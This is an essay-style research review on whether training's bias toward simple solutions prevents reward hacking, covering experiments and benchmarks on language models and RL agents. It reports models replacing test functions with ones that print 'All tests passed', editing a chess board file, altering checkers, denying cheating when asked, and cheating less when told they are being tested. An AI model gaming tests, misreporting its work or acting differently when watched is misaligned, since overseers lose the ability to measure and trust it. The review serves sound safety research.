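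Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to volume. They measured the basin around each solution, which is the region of weights where the loss stays below 0.1, by checking how far it extended in 3,000 random directions. Volume scales with the radius raised to the power of the number of weights, so in a network with 270,000 weights, a basin that is 10% wider in every direction has about $10^{11,000}$ times the volume. For the house numbers, the basins of good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of bad ones. The choice of optimiser mattered much less. Thirteen training methods, two of which did not follow the gradient, all produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model.

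*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) extended the poisoning experiments to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to only about 3% of the original training set made the basins noticeably smaller. The paper calls volume a plausible explanation of why poisoned solutions do not turn up in practice. Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent generalises better than a volume count predicts, which suggests that volume isn't the whole explanation.

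Poisoned networks are a poor model of most exploits. A poisoned network fits its training data, but many of the training points lie in small regions of correct answers surrounded by wrong ones, and a slight change to the weights moves the boundaries of these regions past the points. GenProg's empty list doesn't rely on such regions, and a policy that tampers with every test in the same way needn't either. The basin of such a policy might be larger than that of the intended solution.

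Huang and colleagues also constructed a task that networks get wrong. Points of two colours lie on rings, and a circle between the inner rings separates them. Training finds this circle when the gap between the inner rings is wide, but when the gap is narrow it finds irregular boundaries that pick out individual red points and keep well away from the more numerous blue ones. The circle is much easier to describe, but it passes so close to the points that a small change in the weights would misclassify many of them. Training here favours stability under changes to the weights, which often goes together with a short description but does not in this case.

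### When the simpler rule is the wrong one

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, chose their measure of simplicity before training any networks. They trained each network to sort lists of numbers into two classes. One number in each list was a *linear* feature, for which a single threshold separates the classes. The others were *slab* features, for which the classes alternate in bands. The researchers counted a feature as simpler if it needed fewer linear pieces to separate the classes. A feature with five bands needs four pieces, and one with seven bands needs six. Each feature alone was enough to classify every list correctly.

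They also proved a theorem about a stylised version with one linear feature, one slab feature with three bands, and $d-2$ numbers of pure noise. The network has a single hidden layer of $k$ units. Let $w_{1j}$ be the weight from the linear feature to unit $j$, and $w_{2j}$ the weight from the slab feature. If the starting weights are small and there are enough examples, then after a fixed number of gradient steps, with high probability,

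$$|w_{1j}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right).$$

The weight on the linear feature is larger than the slab weights by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}$. The slab weights barely change from their initial values, although the slab feature predicts the label perfectly. The network still classifies new examples almost without error, so its accuracy doesn't show which feature it uses.

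To find out which features larger networks used, Shah and colleagues scrambled one part of the input at a time so that it was unrelated to the label. The networks did no better than guessing when the linear feature was scrambled, but scrambling all the slab features did not change their performance. This held even for a network given 249 slab features and one linear feature. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy on the same amount of data, so the slab features were not too hard to learn.

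The same thing happened with images. Each image showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks classified them perfectly by the digit alone, and replacing the vehicles made no difference. One of these networks could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when given only the vehicles.

If the designers had wanted a vehicle classifier, the digit rule would be an exploit, and training would find it because of simplicity bias. The same network would suit a designer who wanted a digit reader. Belrose and Pope's examples are like the digit reader because the designers happened to want the rule that training favored.

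These results are hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' ring experiment if "simple" has only one meaning. In the ring experiment, training produced a boundary that was further from the points than an easily described one would have been. In Shah and colleagues' data, training produced a straight boundary, even though a boundary that used all the features would have been further from the points. Huang and colleagues asked what notion of distance networks respect but did not answer the question.

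It's also hard to tell from the data alone what a network will find easy. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measured how well an image network separated different pairs of classes, and found almost no relationship with the distance between the classes' average images. The ranking of the pairs by difficulty varied between types of network. To predict that an exploit is too complex to learn, someone would need a better measure than this distance.

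### Changing the bias

The activation function, which a network applies between its layers, strongly affects which functions are simple for the network. Teney and colleagues searched for better activation functions with two nested loops. The inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and the outer loop adjusted the activation function to improve the network's accuracy on held-out data. The activation function was a chain of about 50 straight segments, so it could be smooth or very jagged.

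The search barely improved on ReLU for image classification, but it often helped a lot on other tasks. When the task was to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten labels, the learned activation functions did clearly better, and the most accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. A single activation function learned for 22 arithmetic and similar tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

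Belrose and Pope write that deep learning would not be economically useful unless it were strongly biased towards the generalisations people want. Teney and colleagues' results suggest that part of this success comes from selection. Researchers settled on today's activation functions by trial and error, largely on image tasks, and people mostly use neural networks where they work well. Success on those tasks is then only weak evidence that a network will generalise as intended on a new task, where nobody has checked whether the bias fits.

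Teney and colleagues also repeated the image-pair test with ten classes. A ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance on the other picture. With a different activation function, the network relied more on the other picture, but its accuracy on that picture stayed below that of a network trained on those pictures alone. With enough training, it came to rely mainly on the digit again. To find this activation function, the researchers needed held-out images in which only one of the two pictures predicted the label, so they had to know about the shortcut already.

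All these networks are small and start from random weights. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work that found a simplicity bias in transformers and language models too. But a language model first converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, and it learns this conversion during training. Teney and colleagues suggest that the conversion could be arbitrarily complex, with the simplicity bias acting only on what comes after it. They mention an experiment in which training only the conversion, with random weights in the rest of the transformer, was enough to learn complex tasks.

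If that is right, we can't rank the rules a language model could learn by counting bands or linear pieces. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to judge code, and every correct program in their data happens to have a confident comment. The model could learn to judge the code or the comment. Which rule it learns would probably depend on which adds less description length. A result for one model might not carry over to its successor.

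### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind in reinforcement learning uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

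*CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, a lead of 3.63% over a baseline that only ran and jumped to the right. That lead could plausibly have come from avoiding monsters and lava, so the result is not strong evidence that the agent had partly learned to seek the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different wrong rules, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

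In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Colour isn't obviously simpler than shape, and without the experiment one could have argued plausibly for either.

The coin problem was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to go for coins anywhere.

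People who are worried about AI can cite this experiment because the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct and its training scores were good. Optimists can point out that adding only a few random levels fixed the problem. A commenter on the counting essay noted that the agent could instead have learned a strange policy that fit those levels and still failed elsewhere. There are astronomically many such policies, but they seem more complicated than going for the coin.

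The coin result is compatible with both sides of the argument. Running right was simpler than finding the coin, which was simpler than the far-fetched alternatives. Training produced the simplest rule that fit the data, and changing 2% of the levels was enough to change which rule that was.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from a badly specified reward. Once the coin moves, running right scores poorly on the same reward the agent trained on, so training on a few levels with randomly placed coins can correct the behavior. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, moving the coin would not have helped, because running right would still have earned the full reward. The remedy works only if the intended rule earns more reward than the other rule on the added levels.

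### When the scores stop being equal

Placing the coin randomly in some levels also means that the two rules no longer earn equal reward. Going by the baseline in *CoinRun*, an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it by accident in roughly half of those levels. If 2% of levels are random, the agent misses the reward in about 1% of all levels. A difference of around 1% in average reward was therefore enough to remove much of the simpler behaviour. Here the designers wanted the higher-scoring rule, but training would similarly favour a more complicated exploit that earned 1% more reward than the intended behaviour.

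The poisoned networks support the same conclusion. Their basins were smaller than those of ordinary solutions by thousands of orders of magnitude, but gradient descent found them easily once the loss rewarded failure on the extra examples. That was a large change to the loss, so the result doesn't show how small an advantage in the loss would have been enough.

Another result is more encouraging for the argument that simplicity bias protects against exploits. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner, then let it appear anywhere within an increasingly large region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there. This may have lost them little reward, since they could still find the cheese by heading for the corner and then looking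 around.

Shah and colleagues made their linear feature give the right answer only 95% of the time, while every slab feature, now with seven bands, still gave it every time. The networks used the linear feature anyway and got about 95% of new examples right, and an extensive search over training settings didn't change this. Of all the results here, this one comes closest to supporting the argument that simplicity bias protects against exploits, because the networks used a simple rule when a more complex one would have done better. However, their accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%. They had apparently memorised most of the exceptions, so the slab features could add little to the score that training was improving.

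These experiments show that when two rules score equally well, training often produces the simpler one, sometimes to the complete exclusion of the other, whether or not it is the rule the designers wanted. None of them tested a complicated exploit against a simpler intended solution that scored lower. That kind of test is needed to measure how much extra score would overcome the bias toward simplicity.

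## Reinforcement-learning runs in which a loophole pays

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with a known loophole and recorded how often the models used it. In most of these experiments, exploiting the loophole earned the same reward on a given problem as a correct answer. But the models got many of the problems wrong, so over a whole run the exploit scored higher than honest attempts. These runs therefore test whether simplicity bias can stop a model from learning a higher-scoring exploit more directly than experiments in which the competing rules score equally well.

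### Failed exploits, honest work, then successful exploits

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises. They used GRPO, the group-based method described earlier for DeepSeek. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. Wu and Tang deliberately left a loophole that let a program replace the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested doing this.

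The same models solved few new problems after Wu and Tang trained them without the loophole, with Phi-4-mini solving 15.2% and Llama 6.8%. If every program compiles, a model that solves a share $q$ of the problems gets an average reward of $0.5 + 3q$. That is about 0.96 for Phi-4-mini, while an exploit that always works gets 3.5.

In roughly the first ten steps of training, a large share of the programs replaced the test function, but most of these attempts failed because the new function contained checks that the model's own solution could not pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems. They then went back to replacing the test function, now with one that checked nothing and printed a message such as "All tests passed".

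By the end of training, Phi-4-mini used the loophole on 99.9% of new problems and Llama on 78.9%. With the loophole closed, they solved only 1.2% and 1.9%. The three phases appeared with all five random seeds tried for each model. Wu and Tang also trained two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whose developers had already used reinforcement learning on them. These ended with exploit rates of 79.0% and 75.2%.

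### What held the models back in the middle phase

The sample programs that Wu and Tang reproduce do not fit an optimistic reading of the middle phase, in which simplicity bias leads the models to abandon a convoluted exploit and return to the task. At step 5, Phi-4-mini wrote a program to decide whether two strings are one edit apart, followed by a test function with three checks. In one check, it gave "no" as the expected answer for "abc" and "abdc", although inserting a "d" turns the first string into the second. At step 100, the model's test function did little more than print that all tests pass.

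The successful exploit was therefore shorter than both the failed one and almost any real solution to a medium or hard problem. If training had simply favoured the shortest way to score, the models should have learned to use the print statement first.

The early programs may not have been attempts to cheat. Programmers often write a few checks below a function, and a model that has learned from their code will do the same. Wu and Tang count such a program as an attempted exploit because its checks replace the real ones. The first phase might reflect an ordinary habit that faded because the checks were wrong and the programs earned little. Wu and Tang suggest, but did not test, that the honest attempts in the middle phase taught the models what kind of output passes, which made the later exploits more effective. Both explanations hold that the models lacked a working exploit, and neither involves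 a preference for simple solutions.

Two further experiments show what ended the middle phase. In the first, Wu and Tang changed the training problems to easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to the exploit, while Llama, which solved fewer, did return. In the second, Wu and Tang limited how many correct programs could count towards each update, to between 50 and 10 of the 256 programs the model wrote at each step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models switched to the exploit.

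The second experiment is more informative because the limit changes how strongly training reinforces honest work without making the honest solution or the exploit more complex. Simplicity bias may have caused some delay at every limit, but it cannot explain why the delay shrank as honest work received less reward.

### Making the exploit take more steps

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that models exploit a loophole when that is easier than solving the task. In one experiment, the researchers put the correct answer in front of each maths problem, presented as the problem's identification number, and did not tell the model that it was the answer. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, learned to copy the number, and failed when the researchers removed or changed it.

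To measure how much reasoning the exploit needed, the researchers cut the model's written reasoning short at various points and made it answer immediately. The model that copied the number usually got the reward after a small part of its reasoning, while a model trained without the loophole needed nearly all of it. This is expected when the answer is in the prompt, but it supports the premise for this loophole.

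Another experiment, with the larger Qwen2.5-7B, directly varied the effort needed to recover the answer. The answer was given either as a plain number, such as 12, or as an expression that took one, two or three steps of arithmetic to work out, such as 3×3+3. With the plain number, reward came close to its maximum within a few training steps. Each extra step of arithmetic slowed this down, but all four runs ended with nearly full reward.

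This is the most direct test here of how an exploit's complexity affects training. The extra complexity delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. However, the arithmetic mainly adds computation time. It adds little description length, because "work out the expression in front of the question" is the same rule whether the expression takes one step or three. Even three steps of arithmetic are probably much less work than most of the maths problems. The exploit was the easier option in all four runs, so they did not test what happens when it is harder.

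Wang and colleagues tried another loophole, in which the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B models kept their usual reasoning and added a minus sign to the final answer, although the simplest exploit would be to answer −1 every time. Always answering −1 takes fewer bits to describe from scratch, but adding a minus sign may be the smaller change for a model that already writes out maths solutions. This fits the idea that added description length matters more than total description length, although Wang and colleagues did not set out to test it. Dropping the unnecessary reasoning also would not have increased the reward.

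### Restricting the direction of the updates

A result more favourable to the optimists comes from Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They used the loophole with the disguised answer to train Qwen2.5-3B, and studied how its weights moved. A network stores most of its weights in matrices. If $W_0$ is one of these matrices before training and $W_t$ is the same matrix after $t$ steps, we can write the change as

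$$W_t - W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each term picks out one pattern in the matrix's input, $v_i$, and pushes the output in one direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The terms run from strongest to weakest, so $u_1$ is the main direction in which training has changed the output.

Deng and colleagues compared $u_1$ at step 20 with $u_1$ at step 80, on a scale where 1 means the direction has not changed. In a run without the loophole, the average was around 0.8 for nearly every type of matrix. In a run with the loophole, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and values in the worst layers sometimes fell below 0.1.

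They then tried to prevent the model from learning to exploit the loophole. They first trained it briefly on clean worked examples and recorded the strongest 1, 5 or 10 directions of change. During reinforcement learning, they removed any part of the gradient that pointed outside those directions. Ordinary training reached a reward of about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps by exploiting the loophole. With one permitted direction, training did not reach that reward in 400 steps, and with five or ten, the model did not exploit the loophole for about 200 steps.

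The restriction also did not seem to harm the model's real ability at maths. After two passes through the data, the restricted models scored between 0.510 and 0.529 on problems without the loophole, while the model from ordinary training scored zero. The highest score at any point was 0.541, by a model with ten permitted directions.

These results partly support the optimists because they suggest that honest improvement needs only a few stable directions of change, and that this exploit needs others. A strong enough preference for the directions that honest improvement needs can then protect against an exploit that scores higher. The model can also keep improving at the task, so a restriction strong enough to stop exploits doesn't have to stop useful learning.

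But the researchers had to impose that preference on gradient descent. Under ordinary training, the model was exploiting the loophole within about 50 steps. The permitted directions also came from clean examples, so the method favours changes that resemble honest training, whether or not they are simple. A change of direction also does not measure complexity, because a model that switches from solving problems to copying answers will probably change direction even though copying is simpler. The method also makes the gradient smaller, so slower learning may explain some of the delay. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole.

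They also tested a more general bias using sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards wide basins. The experiments with poisoned networks linked such basins to good generalisation. After one pass through the data, this method scored 0.44 on problems without the loophole, compared with 0.19 for ordinary training. After two passes, both scored zero. Strengthening a bias that often helps networks generalise delayed the exploit, but training still ended up favouring the higher reward.

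### When training settles for a lower reward

A preference for short solutions can also keep a model from the intended behaviour. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted small grid games into text and trained four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on them. In some games, the reward differs from a hidden score for doing what the designers wanted. The prompt included the grid and the possible moves but left out the goal and the reward. Before training, all four models scored near the minimum, and the gap between reward and hidden score appeared only later.

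In the game Boat Race, the designers want the player to complete laps, but the player earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. The two largest models earned a reward of about 22 this way, while their hidden score ended near zero. Completing laps would have earned them about 50.

The intended behaviour therefore scored higher than the exploit, but training still produced the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models found the back-and-forth trick immediately and never completed a lap, so training had no lap to reinforce. This is still the higher-score case, since the models never produced the intended behaviour.

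Cotra challenged optimists to predict cases in which training leaves reward uncollected. Boat Race is roughly such a case, except that training missed the honest behaviour. A lap takes a long series of correct moves, while the trick takes two. If longer behaviour is harder to find by chance, that can protect against complicated exploits, but it can equally keep a model from learning complicated honest work.

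In a second game, the short route to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want the player to always avoid the tile. The models learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. Çağatan and Zhao tried to fix this by rewarding individual moves more precisely, by giving the model a longer record of its own moves, and by encouraging it to explore. None of these removed the problem, although encouraging exploration delayed it.

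A third game shows the same difficulty without any loophole. The designers want the player to cross an island without stepping into the water, and the reward matches that aim. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. This scored better than wandering about because each move carried a small penalty and the water ended the game quickly. At 14 billion weights, one run learned to reach the goal, but others did not.

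### How often the exploit appears at the start

The same exploit can spread in one model and never appear in another, and the exploit's complexity alone does not explain the difference. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt contained two files, one with the puzzle and one with the code that checked the answer, and the model could change either. It could earn reward by solving the puzzle, making the puzzle easier or making the check always succeed.

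Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning without any special preparation. Two learned to exploit the loophole, and the other six got better at solving puzzles. All eight could have used the loophole, and making a check return "True" takes less code than solving most puzzles. A strong preference for the simplest way to earn reward would have led all eight to exploit it.

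Before reinforcement learning, they trained several of the models on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. All the examples had passed the check, but about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B then learned the exploit during reinforcement learning and ended up using it on 96.3% of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before the initial training, its exploit rate stayed close to zero throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles.

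This is good news for developers who can clean their data, because the model did not learn an exploit that was available for the whole run. But it is weak evidence for simplicity bias, since the exploit's code was equally short in both runs. The examples changed how familiar the model was with the exploit, and therefore how much description length the exploit added. Llama-3.1-8B barely used the exploit even after the same preparation, and Khalifa and colleagues suggest that its earlier training may be the reason.

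A further experiment used three small models, each prepared with 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% involved cheating. Models given more cheating examples generally started exploiting the loophole earlier. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached an exploit rate of about 80% with all three proportions, so for that model the proportion mainly affected the timing.

The form of the exploit also depended on how the model learned it. After seeing o4-mini's examples, Qwen2.5-7B almost always changed the check. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to match an expression it could compute. This takes more work than making the check return "True", but training reinforced the exploit the model had found.

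Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this dependence into a prediction. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, with a second language model as the judge of its answers. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of worthless answer, Lyu and colleagues calculated its *exposure*,

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR},$$

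where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting model's answers that are of this kind, and FPR is the share of them that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the number of times per step that training would reward the exploit at the start.

Without being taught these answers, the model gave them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and no exploit took hold in 300 steps of training. Lyu and colleagues therefore taught the model 14 kinds of worthless answer beforehand, at rates they chose. The model then began to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. The exploit that took hold first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

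The formula does not include the exploit's length. In one run, the model first adopted a longer exploit, and the single brace later overtook it. Lyu and colleagues found that whenever a later exploit overtook the first, the judge accepted the later one more often. So a higher score was enough to explain the change, even when training moved to the shortest possible answer.

The evidence comes from one small model and from exploits the researchers planted. A low starting rate protected this model for 300 steps, but it may not protect a model that is trained for much longer or is better at finding exploits.

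### Comparing the runs with the argument's predictions

If simplicity bias protects against exploits, exploits should be rarer when they are longer than the honest solution and more common when the task is hard. According to recent work cited in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a model's choice of strategy should similarly depend on how complex the exploit is relative to honest work and on how well the model can search.

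The evidence supports the prediction that exploits are more likely to take hold on hard tasks. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, an exploit took hold only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse. Phi-4-mini's return to the exploit on harder LeetCode problems fits this pattern.

But the reward explains this result without any appeal to simplicity. Suppose that the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers to a question and gives each accepted answer a reward of 1. The average reward is $q$, so after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage of an accepted answer is

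$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the judges that were easy to fool accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems, which gave each accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61% to 67% of answers to easy problems, where the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. Training therefore reinforces the same worthless answer much more strongly on a hard problem, because fewer honest answers are accepted alongside it.

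The order of the problems can have a similar effect. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on LeetCode problems in 325 runs. Exploits became dominant earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orderings. Deng et al. suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when correct programs are rare and exploits have little competition.

They also found that a model that used exploits more often before training did not necessarily get to using them in half of its answers sooner. This is consistent with the results of Lyu and colleagues, who predicted which of several exploits would take hold first within a single run. The time a model takes to reach that rate can still depend on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per question.

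One loophole in these runs closely resembles the lookup table from the sorting example. The prompt included some example tests, and a program earned full reward if it passed either those examples or the complete set of tests. Programs that stored the answers to the examples came to dominate training, although they were initially much rarer than programs that passed the examples but were simply wrong.

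A table of only a few answers can easily be shorter than a program that solves the problem, so a model's use of the table does not count against a preference for short descriptions. A better test would show the model many more examples. If simplicity mattered enough, the model should then stop using the table, even on problems it cannot solve honestly.

The table below compares the exploits with honest work in the main experiments.

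| Experiment | Exploit | Compared with honest work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Tang | Replace the test function | Shorter | Dominant in both main models |
| Wang and colleagues | Work out the answer from the disguised number | Less computation | Nearly full reward at all four levels of effort |
| Deng and colleagues | Copy the disguised answer | Less computation | Fast in ordinary training, delayed by the restriction |
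| Çağatan and Zhao | Step on and off one tile | Shorter | Learned by models of every size |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Change the puzzle or the check | Usually shorter | Learned by two of eight models without preparation |
| Lyu and colleagues | Give a worthless answer that the judge accepts | Shorter | 12 of 21 runs on hard problems |
| Deng, Bie and Ponomareva | Replace the tests or store the example answers | Usually shorter | Timing varied with the training setup |

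None of these experiments includes an exploit clearly longer than the honest solution, so they do not test the narrower claim that training avoids convoluted exploits. They do count against the broader claim that training avoids exploits in general. They also show that a model can fail to learn a short exploit, so failure to learn an exploit is not by itself evidence that the exploit is too complex.

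Lyu and colleagues describe other recent coding experiments, called CATCH, in which the timing of reward hacking depended on how often the model used the exploit at the start and how hard it was to earn reward. Wang and colleagues' arithmetic steps remain the clearest case here in which researchers changed how much effort an exploit took during training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar comparison for models that had finished training, which cheated less often when the file containing the answer was harder to find.

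## Exploits observed in finished models

Most public evidence about exploits comes from tests of models that have finished training. The weights don't change during these tests, so the score can't reinforce any behaviour. The model's behaviour shows what training produced, but many different training runs could have produced the same behaviour.

### Thirteen models on the same tasks

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models long technical tasks, such as tracing a fault through server logs or speeding up a program. Each model could run commands and read and write files. The prompt did not mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the model's workspace recomputed the answers, and separate rules searched the log of each run for exploits, such as reading the grader's files or inventing intermediate results.

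Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits, while OpenAI's o3 used them in 11.8% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, at 13.9% (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%). DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6% (0.1% to 2.6%). R1-Zero's rate was higher than V3's in all four kinds of task.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, whereas V3's later training relied mostly on worked examples. Thaman treats the gap in their exploit rates as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more exploits, but not as a clean test, because the two models differ in everything that followed pretraining. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to cheat or the worked examples taught V3 not to. Testing the base model they share would help separate these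 explanations.

The tasks and files were identical for both models, so the exploits were equally long. Their length can't explain why one model used them over twenty times as often.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and the same available exploits. A typical success without an exploit took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. The increase from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not statistically significant by itself.

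Thaman concludes that models exploit a task when cheating is simpler than honest work. The result fits that account, but honest work was also more likely to fail on the hard versions, so the models may have been responding to their chances of success. The choice of model also mattered more than this change in difficulty, since V3's exploit rate on the hard tasks, 3.9%, was still far below R1-Zero's on the standard ones.

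### The same model on different tests

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of evaluation and safety but does not combine their results into one figure, because their tests and scoring rules differ too much. It also cautions that reported cases of frontier models exploiting their tests do not show how common such behaviour is.

o3's exploit rate differed so much between two tests that an average would not describe its behaviour on either. It used exploits in 11.8% of runs on Thaman's standard tasks. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. In that experiment, o3 hacked the chess environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game.

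In the chess experiment, only the exploit could win, so this is an extreme case of an exploit scoring higher than legitimate play. The exploit was also short, because o3 edited the file that stored the board instead of playing a whole game.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, but gives no rate. They could have cheated in one run in a thousand or in nearly every run. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked, so asking them is a poor way to detect it.

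### One model, three estimates

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, found that its estimate of the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

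The rule for scoring cheating can greatly affect the result. Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if the five runs are left out. Only the first rule puts these tasks beyond the model's time horizon.

Every run on several informative long tasks must have involved cheating, because METR had no data left for those tasks once it removed the runs with cheating. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. The time horizon depends on where success falls to 50%, and a few long tasks can move that point a long way. The 24-fold gap between the lowest and highest estimates therefore doesn't mean that the model cheated 24 times as often as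 it worked honestly.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's abilities. The figures also don't show whether the model could have solved the same tasks honestly. Its cheating might reflect a preference for the easier of two successful methods, or the exploit might have been the only method that would succeed. METR adds that the wording of the prompt and the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

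### Lower rates in newer models

Optimists can point to several falls in exploit rates, some of them from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, compares it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that no model could complete honestly. On coding problems, the exploit rate fell from 45.0% for Opus 4.6 to 37.5% for Mythos Preview, and from 37.5% to 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. On tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, the rate fell from 24.0% to 13.3%, and from 31.6% to 3.8% when the prompt discouraged cheating.

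A model can pass these tasks only by cheating, and in most runs Mythos Preview didn't cheat. This resembles the uncollected reward that Cotra challenged optimists to predict, but her challenge was about training, and these are tests of a finished model. The effect of the prompt also counts against the complexity of exploits as the reason the model didn't cheat, since a sentence that discourages cheating doesn't make an exploit more complex.

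Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Among four models released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports more rates from the same tracker: 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

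Very capable models can therefore have low cheating rates, which counts against the view that greater ability must bring more cheating. The low rates are weaker evidence for simplicity bias. Converted to bits with $-\log_2 p$, the average rates correspond to about 7 bits for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both models took the same tests, so most of that difference probably reflects how their developers trained them. A developer can make a simple exploit improbable by penalising it or by training on examples of honest work.

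A low rate may also mean that the model has recognised that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it to take a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

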